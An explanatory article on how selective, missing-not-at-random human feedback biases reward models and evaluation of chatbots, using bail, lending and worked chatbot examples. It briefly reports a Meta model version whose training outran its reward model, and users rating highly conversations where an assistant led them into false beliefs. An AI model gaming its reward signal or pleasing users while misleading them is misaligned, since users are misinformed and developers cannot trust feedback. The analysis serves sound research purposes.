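# Learning from human feedback when people choose which cases get a label

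## How feedback on AI responses is collected and where it goes missing

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, which makes it fluent but does little to make it truthful or good at following instructions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use people's judgements of the model's responses to train it to produce responses that people approve of. Companies also use such judgements to monitor a product after release. For example, they can track how satisfied a chatbot's users seem to be by putting a thumbs-up button under every answer.

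People judge only a small share of a model's responses. Companies leave some unjudged on purpose, because paying contractors to review them is expensive, and others go unjudged because most users ignore the feedback button. How the judged responses differ from the rest affects what a model can learn from the feedback and what a company can conclude from it.

### From judgements to a trained model

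*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and later developers still broadly follow the same method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts (the text users send), and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked responses generated by the company's models, four to nine at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses produced 36 comparisons.

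OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses the contractors would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that nobody had labeled, the reward model scored the answers in place of contractors, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

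To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call a prompt together with one response a case, and write X for it. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, starts from the assumption that every item has a strength p, a positive number, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Neural networks naturally produce scores that may be negative, so the next step is to write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

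$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(X_A)}}{e^{r(X_A)} + e^{r(X_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X_A) - r(X_B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training minimises the loss −log P(the rater's chosen response beats the rejected one). The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

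The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether any of the responses was good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

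The formula also assumes that scores can represent people's preferences, which is not always true. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern no set of scores can reproduce. They also point out that the same formula underlies direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Skipping the reward model therefore does not fix a problem in how people came to make the comparisons.

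In the reinforcement-learning stage the developer maximises

$$E[r(X)] - \beta \cdot KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where π is the language model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the responses that π produces. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting point (KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are). Developers include the penalty because a reward model is a guess based on a limited set of judged responses, and a language model that optimises hard against the guess can end up among responses where the guess is bad.

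Something like this seems to have happened at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chat models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50 to 65% for the versions that went well, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When Meta randomly assigned users to the new or old model for a week, active users given the new one used it 2.9% less than those given the old one. The team concluded that training had changed the model so much that its reward model was no longer reliable, and has since tried to keep win rates on user traffic below 65%. One failed version can't prove this, and Meta measured engagement rather than the quality of the answers, but the gap between the two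 win rates fits the team's explanation.

### What counts as a label

A label is any information about a case that comes from a person or a later event. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even when the rater could choose among several degrees of preference. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is simpler because it gives a single bit about a single response, and some methods train on it directly.

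Companies also infer satisfaction from users' behaviour, which is called implicit feedback. Nie and colleagues tested five user signals, including a "love" emoji and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only two, continuing and the thumbs-up, to help select training examples, because the others were less reliable. The preferences of trained annotators remained the main source of reward.

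### Where a case can lose its chance of a label

After a user types a question, people and programs make a series of choices before a judgement of the response reaches a training set, and a case can drop out at each choice.

Selection starts with the prompts, where developers apply sensible rules that make the labelled prompts differ from the traffic by design. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and used none from customers who had built the models into their own products. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, accepted at most 200 from any one user, and removed from the training data any that contained personal information. They also told the contractors to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, so the vaguest requests are among those without labels. Meta's pipeline also removes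 near-duplicates, limits any one character to 3% of the conversations, however popular, and reserves at least 10% of the sample for opening turns.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes active learning, in which an algorithm picks individual comparisons for people to judge, choosing those where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Developers want the labels to be skewed this way because a judgement on a doubtful pair provides more information for training than one on an obvious pair.

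People can only rate responses that a model has generated. The logging policy is the model or rule that chose the responses people rated. Most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models trained only to imitate contractors' answers, and some came from models that had been through reinforcement learning. Developers try to collect comparisons on responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently and a reward model works best on text similar to its training data. As the language model changes, the old labels become less representative of its behaviour.

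Annotators see only some of the responses that models generate. Meta's team generated alternative responses for ranking, then filtered the pairs by difference in length and number of emojis, among other things. Raters often favour longer answers, and the team did not want the reward model to mistake length for quality. The filter addresses this bias, but it leaves the reward model with no direct evidence on pairs outside the limits. Users of a finished product typically see one response and have nothing to compare it with, although ChatGPT has at times shown two side by side.

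Users rarely rate responses, even when they can. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Of roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They attribute this to developers having no reason to interrupt their work. Rates differ considerably between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that on a public chatbot, 2.6% of messages received a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down, and 31% of users had given at least one such rating.

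Experts and moderators who check a model's work review only some of the cases. At Meta, automatic classifiers screen the characters that users create, and people review those that the classifiers are uncertain about or that someone has reported. If the classifiers confidently pass a harmful character and nobody reports it, a person may never review it. Statisticians call a closely related problem "selective labels", in which a person's earlier decision, rather than a classifier's, determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

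Developers sometimes discard labels after collecting them. For decisions about when a character should produce an image, Meta had several people review each example and kept only the examples with high agreement, which removes the cases that people find hard. Lambert writes that buyers of preference data often have to discard more of the early batches, because quality is poor while the vendor and customer are still settling the instructions.

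### Cases, ground truth and selection

Y is the ground truth, the quantity the label is meant to record, and it is defined even for cases without a label. In the simplest setting, Y = 1 for a good response and Y = 0 for a bad one. S indicates selection, with S = 1 if the case received a label and S = 0 if it did not.

Keeping Y separate from the label matters because raters make mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they seemed to have taken on a false belief from the assistant. Contractors can make mistakes too, because they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. It also isn't always obvious what Y should be. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in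 the final evaluation, so a helpful answer to a dangerous question could count as good in training and bad in the evaluation.

The propensity is the probability that a given case receives a label. We write it as P(S = 1 | X) if it depends only on what the model can see, and as P(S = 1 | X, Y) if it also depends on whether the response was good. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume the second case for user ratings, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond, so P(S = 1 | Y = 0) > P(S = 1 | Y = 1). The average rating then estimates E[Y | S = 1], the average quality of the rated responses, but the company wanted E[Y], the average quality of all responses. If the propensity varies with Y even among cases with the same X, the absence of a rating is itself evidence about quality. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

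Developers may assign a value to missing feedback. Meta's team trained a classifier to predict thumbs-up reactions, labeling each response 1 if it received one and 0 otherwise. A response that pleased someone who never uses the button therefore gets the same label as one the user disliked. The classifier predicts whether a thumbs-up will appear, which depends on the user's habits as well as on the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example of a user who is happy with an answer but doesn't copy it.

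The usual checks on a reward model leave out the cases with S = 0, which have no label. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on. This is a respectable result, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and it suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. But every comparison in the test had a label, so a reward model could do just as well on it and still be badly wrong about the kinds of case that never reach a rater.

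### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 responses in friendly chats and 5,000 answers to factual questions, and that 60% of the chat responses and 80% of the factual answers are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 10% of the good chat responses and a thumbs-down to only 2% of the bad ones. People who look up a fact mostly leave without rating the answer, so they give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 4% of the bad ones.

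The numbers are invented, and the example generously assumes that raters never give a thumbs-up to a bad response or a thumbs-down to a good one. Since every label is correct, any error must come from which responses were labeled. The company sees the type of each response and the thumbs, but not the "Good" and "Bad" columns.

| Type of response | Good | Bad | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating |
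|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 3,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 40 | 4,660 |
| Factual | 4,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 4,920 |

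## Selective labels and informative missingness

Before a criminal trial, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail. Courts would like to predict who will fail to appear on the trial date. They can train a model on past defendants, but they know whether a defendant came back only if the judge released them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an earlier human decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

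Here X is the part of the defendant's record available to the model, S = 1 if the judge released the defendant, and Y = 1 if the defendant would appear in court if released. Y is also defined for detained defendants, but no one can observe it.

Lenders can see whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Where the model was stricter than the company's loan officers, D'Amour could check it against repayment records, because the officers had made those loans. Where the model was more lenient, there was no loan and so no record. The company could therefore measure what it would save by refusing more people, but not what would happen if it lent to people it had been turning away.

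### What training on labelled cases estimates

Among cases with the same X, the prediction that minimises average log loss is the fraction with Y = 1. Training can use only the labelled cases, so with enough data a flexible model approaches P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as a change in the question being answered. The court wants to know how often defendants with a given record would appear in court, but the model estimates how often they appear among those a judge chose to release.

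The quantity the court wants is an average over both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(S=1 \mid X)\,P(Y=1 \mid X,S=1) + P(S=0 \mid X)\,P(Y=1 \mid X,S=0)$$

Subtracting this from what the model learns gives the error:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X,S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(S=0 \mid X)\,\big[P(Y=1 \mid X,S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X,S=0)\big]$$

Among cases with the same X, the error is the share without a label multiplied by the difference between labelled and unlabelled cases in the probability that Y = 1. If some labels are missing, the error is zero only when labelled and unlabelled cases with the same X are equally likely to have Y = 1, which is the definition of labels missing at random.

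An invented example shows how a sensible judge can produce such a difference. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Forty come to the bail hearing with family, and 90% of them would appear for trial if released. The other 60 come alone, and 60% of them would appear. The judge can see who came with family, but the court doesn't record it. The judge releases 30 of the 40 who came with family and 10 of the 60 who came alone, choosing within each group no better than chance. Of the 40 people released, 27 + 6 = 33 appear, so a model trained on them predicts an 82.5% chance of appearing for anyone with this record. If the court trusted the model and released all 100 defendants, 36 + 36 = 72 of them would appear.

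The family's presence is an unobservable, a fact that influenced the decision but isn't in X. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives a defendant's demeanour as another example. If a clerk started recording who came with family, the model could learn the correct figure for each group, 90% for one and 60% for the other.

In the chatbot example the error is large enough to reverse the ranking. Users rated 340 of the chat responses and gave 300 of them a thumbs-up, so chat looks 88% good. They rated 80 of the factual answers and gave 40 a thumbs-up, so factual answers look 50% good. In truth 60% of the chat responses and 80% of the factual answers are good. Bayes' rule, written in odds (the number of good responses for each bad one), shows where the figures come from:

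$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X,S=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid X,S=1)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{P(Y=0 \mid X)} \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid X,Y=1)}{P(S=1 \mid X,Y=0)}$$

The true odds that a chat response is good are 1.5 (60%), but users are five times as likely to leave a rating when the response is good as when it is bad. The odds among rated chat responses are therefore 7.5 (88%). For factual answers, the true odds are 4 (80%), but users are only a quarter as likely to leave a rating when the answer is good as when it is bad, so the odds among rated answers fall to 1 (50%).

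The two propensities affect the figures only through their ratio, so neither wrong figure would change if the company persuaded everyone to use the button twice as often. More traffic would make the company more confident in its estimates without correcting them. With 80 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval for factual answers runs from 39% to 61%. With 8,000, it would run from 49% to 51%, but the estimate would still be 30 points too low.

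### Rubin's three classes

How far labelled cases mislead depends on why the other labels are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three classes, which go back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). For a label Y that may be missing and an X that never is, they are:

- Missing completely at random: P(S = 1 | X, Y) is the same number for every case.
- Missing at random: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). The propensity may vary with X, but among cases with the same X it doesn't vary with Y.
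- Missing not at random: the propensity varies with Y even among cases with the same X. This is informative missingness.

Stef van Buuren illustrates the three kinds of missing data with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, the readings are missing at random, provided somebody recorded the surface and the failures are otherwise random. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the readings are missing not at random, and the average of the recorded weights is too low. Van Buuren also gives an example from opinion research that is closer to the thumbs-up button, in which people with weak opinions may answer less often.

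A variant of the chatbot example illustrates the middle class. Suppose users rate 10% of chat responses and 2% of factual answers, regardless of quality. They rate 500 chat responses, of which 300 are good, and 100 factual answers, of which 80 are good. The company correctly estimates that 60% of chat responses and 80% of factual answers are good. If it pools the ratings, it gets 380 good responses out of 600, or 63%, when the true figure is 70%, because chat makes up half the traffic but five-sixths of the ratings. The company knows the type of every response, so it can correct the pooled figure by weighting each type by its share of traffic, which is the simplest case of reweighting.

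Suppose the company had never recorded the type. Across both types, users rate 380 of the 7,000 good responses (5.4%) and 220 of the 3,000 bad ones (7.3%). Propensity now depends on quality, although no user's behaviour has changed. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues stress in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) that labels are missing at random, or not, only relative to a chosen set of variables. They also point out that the usual modern definition, which covers every pattern of missing data that could occur, is stronger than Rubin's original. Analysts need the stronger version to show that their estimates converge to the true values as data accumulate.

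Mathur and colleagues prove that putting everything a developer has recorded into X can backfire. Their results indicated that an analysis of changes in sexual identity in a Stockholm health cohort should leave out income, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

The same thing could happen with feedback. Suppose good answers prompt fewer follow-up questions, talkative users ask more follow-ups and rate more often, and whether a user rates an answer doesn't depend on its quality. The ratings are then representative. But a good answer that still drew a follow-up probably went to a talkative user, who is more likely to rate it. Among conversations with a follow-up, good answers are therefore rated more often than bad ones, so adding follow-ups to X creates a dependence between quality and rating that wasn't there. For estimates of this kind, Mathur and colleagues recommend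 adjusting for variables that causally affect either the quantity of interest or the chance of observing it, and a follow-up question affects neither.

### Why feedback logs cannot show which class applies

A company that looks at its factual answers sees 40 thumbs-up, 40 thumbs-down and 4,920 answers without a rating. Very different situations would produce exactly those counts:

| Good answers | Bad answers | Chance of a rating if good | Chance of a rating if bad | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
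|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4% | 1% | 40 | 40 |

The top row shows the true case in the example. In the middle row, labels are missing at random and the 50% figure is correct. Any number of good answers from 40 to 4,960 fits the observed ratings equally well, given suitable probabilities that answers get rated.

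The log cannot show whether labels are missing at random, because for each X there are three unknowns and only two independent numbers to estimate them from. The unknowns are the share of answers that are good, the probability that a good answer gets a label, and the probability that a bad one does. The numbers are the shares of answers with a thumbs-up and with a thumbs-down. Assuming that labels are missing at random makes the two probabilities equal and leaves two unknowns, so the model always fits perfectly and no test can reject it. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. The model and its counterpart fit the recorded data equally well but may disagree about the missing data. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) therefore recommends sensitivity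 analysis, in which the analyst varies the untestable assumption and reports how much the conclusion changes.

*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes an exception among models with two yes-or-no variables, both sometimes missing. Some of these models include extra independence assumptions that reduce the number of unknowns to seven. The observed data supply eight numbers, so they can contradict the model.

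A company could run such a test by showing a larger feedback button to a random half of its users. Because the button doesn't affect the quality of the answers, the share of thumbs-up among rated factual answers would be the same in both halves, apart from chance, if labels were missing at random under both buttons. Suppose the larger button raised the propensity to rate from 1% to 6% among satisfied users and from 4% to 9% among dissatisfied users. The share would rise from 50% to 73%, and the company would know that its ratings were not missing at random. Equal shares wouldn't prove that ratings were missing at random, because both buttons could overrepresent dissatisfied users to the same degree.

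### Label noise, proxy labels and a shift in X

Feedback can also mislead for reasons other than selective labels. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the problem would disappear if every case had a label, as it would with selective labels.

Labelling every case would not fix label noise, because the labels themselves contain mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people recruited online chose the better of two AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants often failed to notice. They also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

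A proxy label may be a perfectly accurate measure of the wrong quantity. Liu and colleagues discuss health systems that want to find the patients with the greatest medical need but predict their future costs instead, because billing departments already record costs. Even a complete set of bills would measure spending rather than need. Similarly, a thumbs-up is a proxy if the developer wants to know whether an answer is correct but the user is reporting whether it was pleasing.

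In a shift in X, the labelled cases are a different mix from the cases that matter, but P(Y | X) is the same for both. The altered chatbot example, with its surplus of rated chat, is a pure shift in X. Selection can cause such a shift, but so can a change of customers. For example, a company might have labels for every question that students asked last year and then sell the product to law firms. Selective labels are more harmful when the decision to label depends on unobservables, because the relation between X and Y then differs between labelled and unlabelled cases.

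Developers can also turn a selection problem into a label problem by filling in missing labels. Chang and Wiens study this in medicine in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). Researchers who train models to detect sepsis, for instance, have often counted patients without a test result as healthy. If Y = 1 for a sick patient, T = 1 for a tested patient, and the test is accurate, the recorded label is Y × T, which is 0 for both healthy patients and untested sick ones. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such labels may learn to recommend fewer tests for women.

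*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* uses the same equation for a user who copies an answer only if the answer is good and the user is inclined to copy. Applying it to the chatbot and counting every response without a thumbs-up as bad gives good-response rates of 6% for chat (300 out of 5,000) and 0.8% for factual answers (40 out of 5,000). The ranking is still wrong, and both rates are now implausibly low.

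### Does the concept carry over to AI feedback?

The case for treating feedback on AI responses like bail outcomes rests on four premises:

1. Every response has a true quality Y, whether or not anyone rates it.
2. Only some responses receive a label, and people's choices help determine which.
3. Those choices depend on facts related to Y that are not in X.
4. Developers apply the resulting model, or the resulting figures, to responses in general.

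If all of these conditions hold, the developer needs P(Y | X) but estimates a different distribution. The derivation for bail used only X, Y and S, so it applies here unchanged.

The answer to a factual question is right or wrong before anyone reads it, so it is easy to accept that the response has a true quality. In this respect AI feedback is simpler than bail, where a detained defendant's Y concerns something that never happened. A true quality is harder to accept for questions of value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no opinion until someone asks, and then make one up from cues in the question. If so, a missing label in those cases does not hide an existing opinion. In the two datasets the paper analyses, raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed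 the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

A developer can define Y more modestly, as what a particular group of people would say under particular instructions. Every case then has a Y, though it may be a poor guide to values.

The premises about partial labelling and general use are clearly true of the systems described so far. People's choices also shape the data before anyone thinks of giving feedback. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes "selection in observability", in which a comparison between two items enters the data only if the person had access to both or considered both. An analyst who ignores this may mistake exposure to an item for a preference for it.

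People can reasonably dispute the premise about facts outside X. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) already uses the missing-data set-up to rank language models. For each prompt and each pair of models, its S records whether anyone collected a human preference. The paper assumes overlap and labels missing at random, so it can replace P(Y | X) with P(Y | X, S = 1). The missing-at-random assumption is reasonable when a leaderboard's organiser chooses the pairs, since the organiser knows nothing about the answers that isn't in the data. It is much less reasonable when users choose, because a user knows whether the code ran or the restaurant was open.

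Recommender systems offer a precedent. *BPL* (2025) treats volunteered ratings as missing not at random. In its experiments, which tested models on data from a randomised trial, ordinary training on volunteered ratings produced low errors on items that people were likely to rate and high errors on items that they were unlikely to rate. This result fits the premise but is weak evidence for it, because a shortage of examples would also raise the errors on rarely rated items. Products in a recommender system are also very different from answers to questions.

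### The objection that annotation involves no decision

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, offer the most direct reason to doubt the analogy. They list five ways in which the labels behind a decision aid can depart from what the decision makers care about:

- Outcome measurement error: the recorded outcome is an imperfect stand-in, as when re-arrest stands for reoffending.
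- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome, as when tutoring saves a student from failing.
- Selective labels: the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.
- Selection bias: past decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented in the records.
- Confounding: unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome.

In their framework, only measurement error applies when the outcome does not depend on the decision. A footnote puts labels from human annotators in that category. For example, calling a comment toxic doesn't make it toxic. On this view, the concern with annotators should be the accuracy of their labels, not selective labels.

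Guerdan and colleagues are right that rating a response doesn't change it, which rules out intervention effects. But deciding what to do about an item is different from deciding whether to label it, and their diagram has an arrow only for the effect of the first decision on the outcome. Informative missingness can occur without that effect. It only requires S and Y to be associated among cases with the same X, as happens when a bad answer annoys someone into clicking, or when an unrecorded fact affects both the answer's quality and the click. In the chatbot example, the ratings reversed the truth even though they didn't change any answers. Guerdan and colleagues also exclude tasks that rely on generative models from their scope, and they acknowledge that non-random data collection can cause problems in any setting. Their footnote is best read as a claim about annotators who label whatever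 they receive.

In practice, a missing rating can usually be collected later, unlike a missing outcome in a bail case, because the response remains in the log and a company can pay somebody to rate it. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

How far the objection succeeds depends on what determines S. If a company draws responses by lottery and paid annotators label every one, S depends only on chance, so the labels are missing completely at random and only measurement error is left. Guerdan and colleagues are correct about this case. However, the guarantee covers only the pool in the lottery, so a developer who filters the pool first learns only about the filtered pool. If an algorithm picks the cases using only X, as in active learning, the labels are missing at random and the result is a shift in the distribution of X.

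Voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are at the other extreme. The user decides whether to click after reading the answer, and often knows things about it that the model doesn't. The link between whether a case gets a label (S) and what that label would be (Y) may even be tighter than in bail decisions, because a judge has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, while an unhappy user is reacting to the quality of the answer.

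Incident reports, in which users or staff notify a company of a harmful response, label only bad responses. Among reported cases Y = 0 for every X, so a model trained on reports alone would learn that all responses are bad. Developers therefore have to find good examples elsewhere, and if they use the unreported responses, they repeat the mistake of counting untested patients as healthy. Reports also overrepresent harms that people notice. Suppose a model gives 100 insulting replies and 100 plausible but wrong drug doses, and users report 20 of the insults and one of the doses. Someone who reads only the reports will conclude that insults are 20 times as common as wrong doses.

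Letting annotators skip items can bias an accuracy estimate even when the items are chosen at random, as in the lottery. Suppose annotators receive 1,000 randomly chosen programming answers, of which 700 are correct. They skip 10% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, because subtle bugs in the incorrect answers leave them unsure. They therefore label 630 correct and 180 incorrect answers, and the model appears 78% accurate when its true accuracy is 70%. The error is much smaller than with thumbs because only 19% of the labels are missing. It would not arise if annotators skipped only for reasons visible in the prompt, such as a request that makes no sense. A company can investigate by recording every skip and sending a sample of the skipped items to someone more expert.

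### When experts agree

Even when labels are missing at random, the labeled cases may not be enough to estimate P(Y = 1 | X) for everyone. In the example of the 100 defendants, suppose the court does record who came with family, so X contains everything the judge used, and suppose the judge releases nobody who came alone. Within each group the decision is independent of Y, so the labels are missing at random. But no defendant who came alone has a label, so P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) is undefined for them. The model will still produce a prediction for these defendants by extrapolating from those who came with family.

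Overlap, which requires P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs, fails here. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that analysts should expect this under selective labels. The people who decide which outcomes become visible are trying to predict Y, so they all make the same decision on the cases they find easy. If that decision hides the outcome, those cases never enter the training data. Rules can have the same effect. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, whatever the judge thinks. Skilled experts make the problem worse because they agree more often. Disagreement among decision-makers helps, and Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for evaluating models depends on some judges being more lenient than others.

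De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for the problem in calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the county observes only for those calls whether a child was later removed from home. They used the first call about each of 47,305 children. A model trained on investigated calls gave low risk scores to the calls that workers would almost certainly dismiss. This is reassuring, although there were few such calls.

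The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data. In it, a call counted as investigated only if workers had really investigated it and its estimated chance of investigation was above 90%. Every other call was set to be harmless. In this version, the model's scores did not carry over to the calls that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed. Tests on investigated calls did not reveal this failure. It appeared only when the researchers added dismissed calls to the test set, using the workers' agreement as the label. The experiment shows that a model can pass tests on labelled cases and fail on others, but a constructed dataset can't show how often this happens.

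Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. Recording more of what experts know makes it more plausible that labels are missing at random, but it also makes the experts' decisions easier to predict from X, which pushes propensities towards 0 and 1. Chang and Wiens describe the extreme case in medicine, where doctors test only patients with certain symptoms. They warn that this leaves gaps in the training data and makes propensity-based corrections unstable.

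In AI feedback, some cases have a labeling propensity of zero by design, such as the customer prompts that OpenAI left out and the pairs of responses that Meta filtered out. Agreement among experts can have the same effect without any rule. If every reviewer trusts a model with simple arithmetic, none of them will open those answers. If a new version then starts to get simple arithmetic wrong, neither the review log nor a test set drawn from it will contain examples of the error.

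## Feedback on the response that was given and none on the alternatives

Even if every user honestly rated every answer they received, the company would have no ratings of the answers its chatbot could have given instead. It could work out how well the logging policy had done, but a developer who wants to change the policy needs to know how well other responses would have done.

A case X consists of a prompt q and an action a, which is whatever the system chose, such as a response or a model to answer the prompt. Y(a) denotes the outcome that would occur if the system chose a, which statisticians call a potential outcome. Every prompt has a potential outcome for each possible action, but a log usually contains at most one of them.

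The user's decision whether to leave a rating creates a separate gap, and either gap can occur without the other:

| | Every recorded answer has a label | Only some recorded answers have a label |
|---|---|---|
| **Every alternative tried** | Thirteen models answer each question in a benchmark, and a program marks all the answers | The same thirteen answers, but volunteers rate the ones they choose to |
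| **One alternative tried** | Each coding task goes to one model, and automatic tests check every answer | A chatbot gives one answer, and most users ignore the thumbs |

Paying people to rate more of the logged answers fills in missing ratings but provides no feedback on the alternatives. A developer can often generate the alternatives later and have someone judge them, though that person will rarely be the original user with the original problem.

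### When hard questions go to the better model

Some companies use a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models, often to save money by giving easy queries to a cheap one. Frauen and colleagues, in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that if a router sends harder queries to a larger model, the log can make the larger model look worse. Some invented figures show how:

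| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries answered correctly | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard queries answered correctly | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All queries answered correctly | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

The large model is better on both kinds of query but 21.5 points worse overall, because 90% of its queries were hard. Weighting by share of traffic, as with the pooled chatbot ratings, shows how a model would do if it received every query:

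$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_q P(q)\,P(Y=1 \mid q, A=a)$$

Here q is the kind of query and A is the logged action. Half the queries are easy, so the large model would answer 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% of them all correctly, and the small model 65%.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, tested how much this matters for training a router. They took SPROUT, a benchmark in which 13 models answer each of 44,241 prompts, and simulated a log by keeping one model's answer per prompt. With cost ignored, a router that did not account for how the log assigned models to prompts reached 66.9% accuracy. A router that fitted a separate accuracy prediction for each model reached 83.3%, and one trained on all 13 answers reached 86.0%.

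The simulation favoured models that had answered the particular prompt well. The choice of model therefore depended partly on the outcome, which violates the paper's assumptions, but the corrected router still did well. However, every model in the simulation had some chance of receiving every prompt, which may not be true with a real router that follows fixed rules.

### What the correction assumes

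*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states three assumptions that justify this kind of adjustment, for the case where people compare two responses to a prompt.

Consistency means that the recorded label is the potential outcome for the recorded texts. It fails if the logged text differs from what the person read, for example because the app cut off long answers. If people tend to favour whichever response appears on the left, the recorded action has to include the position. Tsiourvas and colleagues also assume that the action chosen for one query doesn't affect the outcome of another. That is doubtful within a conversation, where an irritating first answer may lower the rating of the second.

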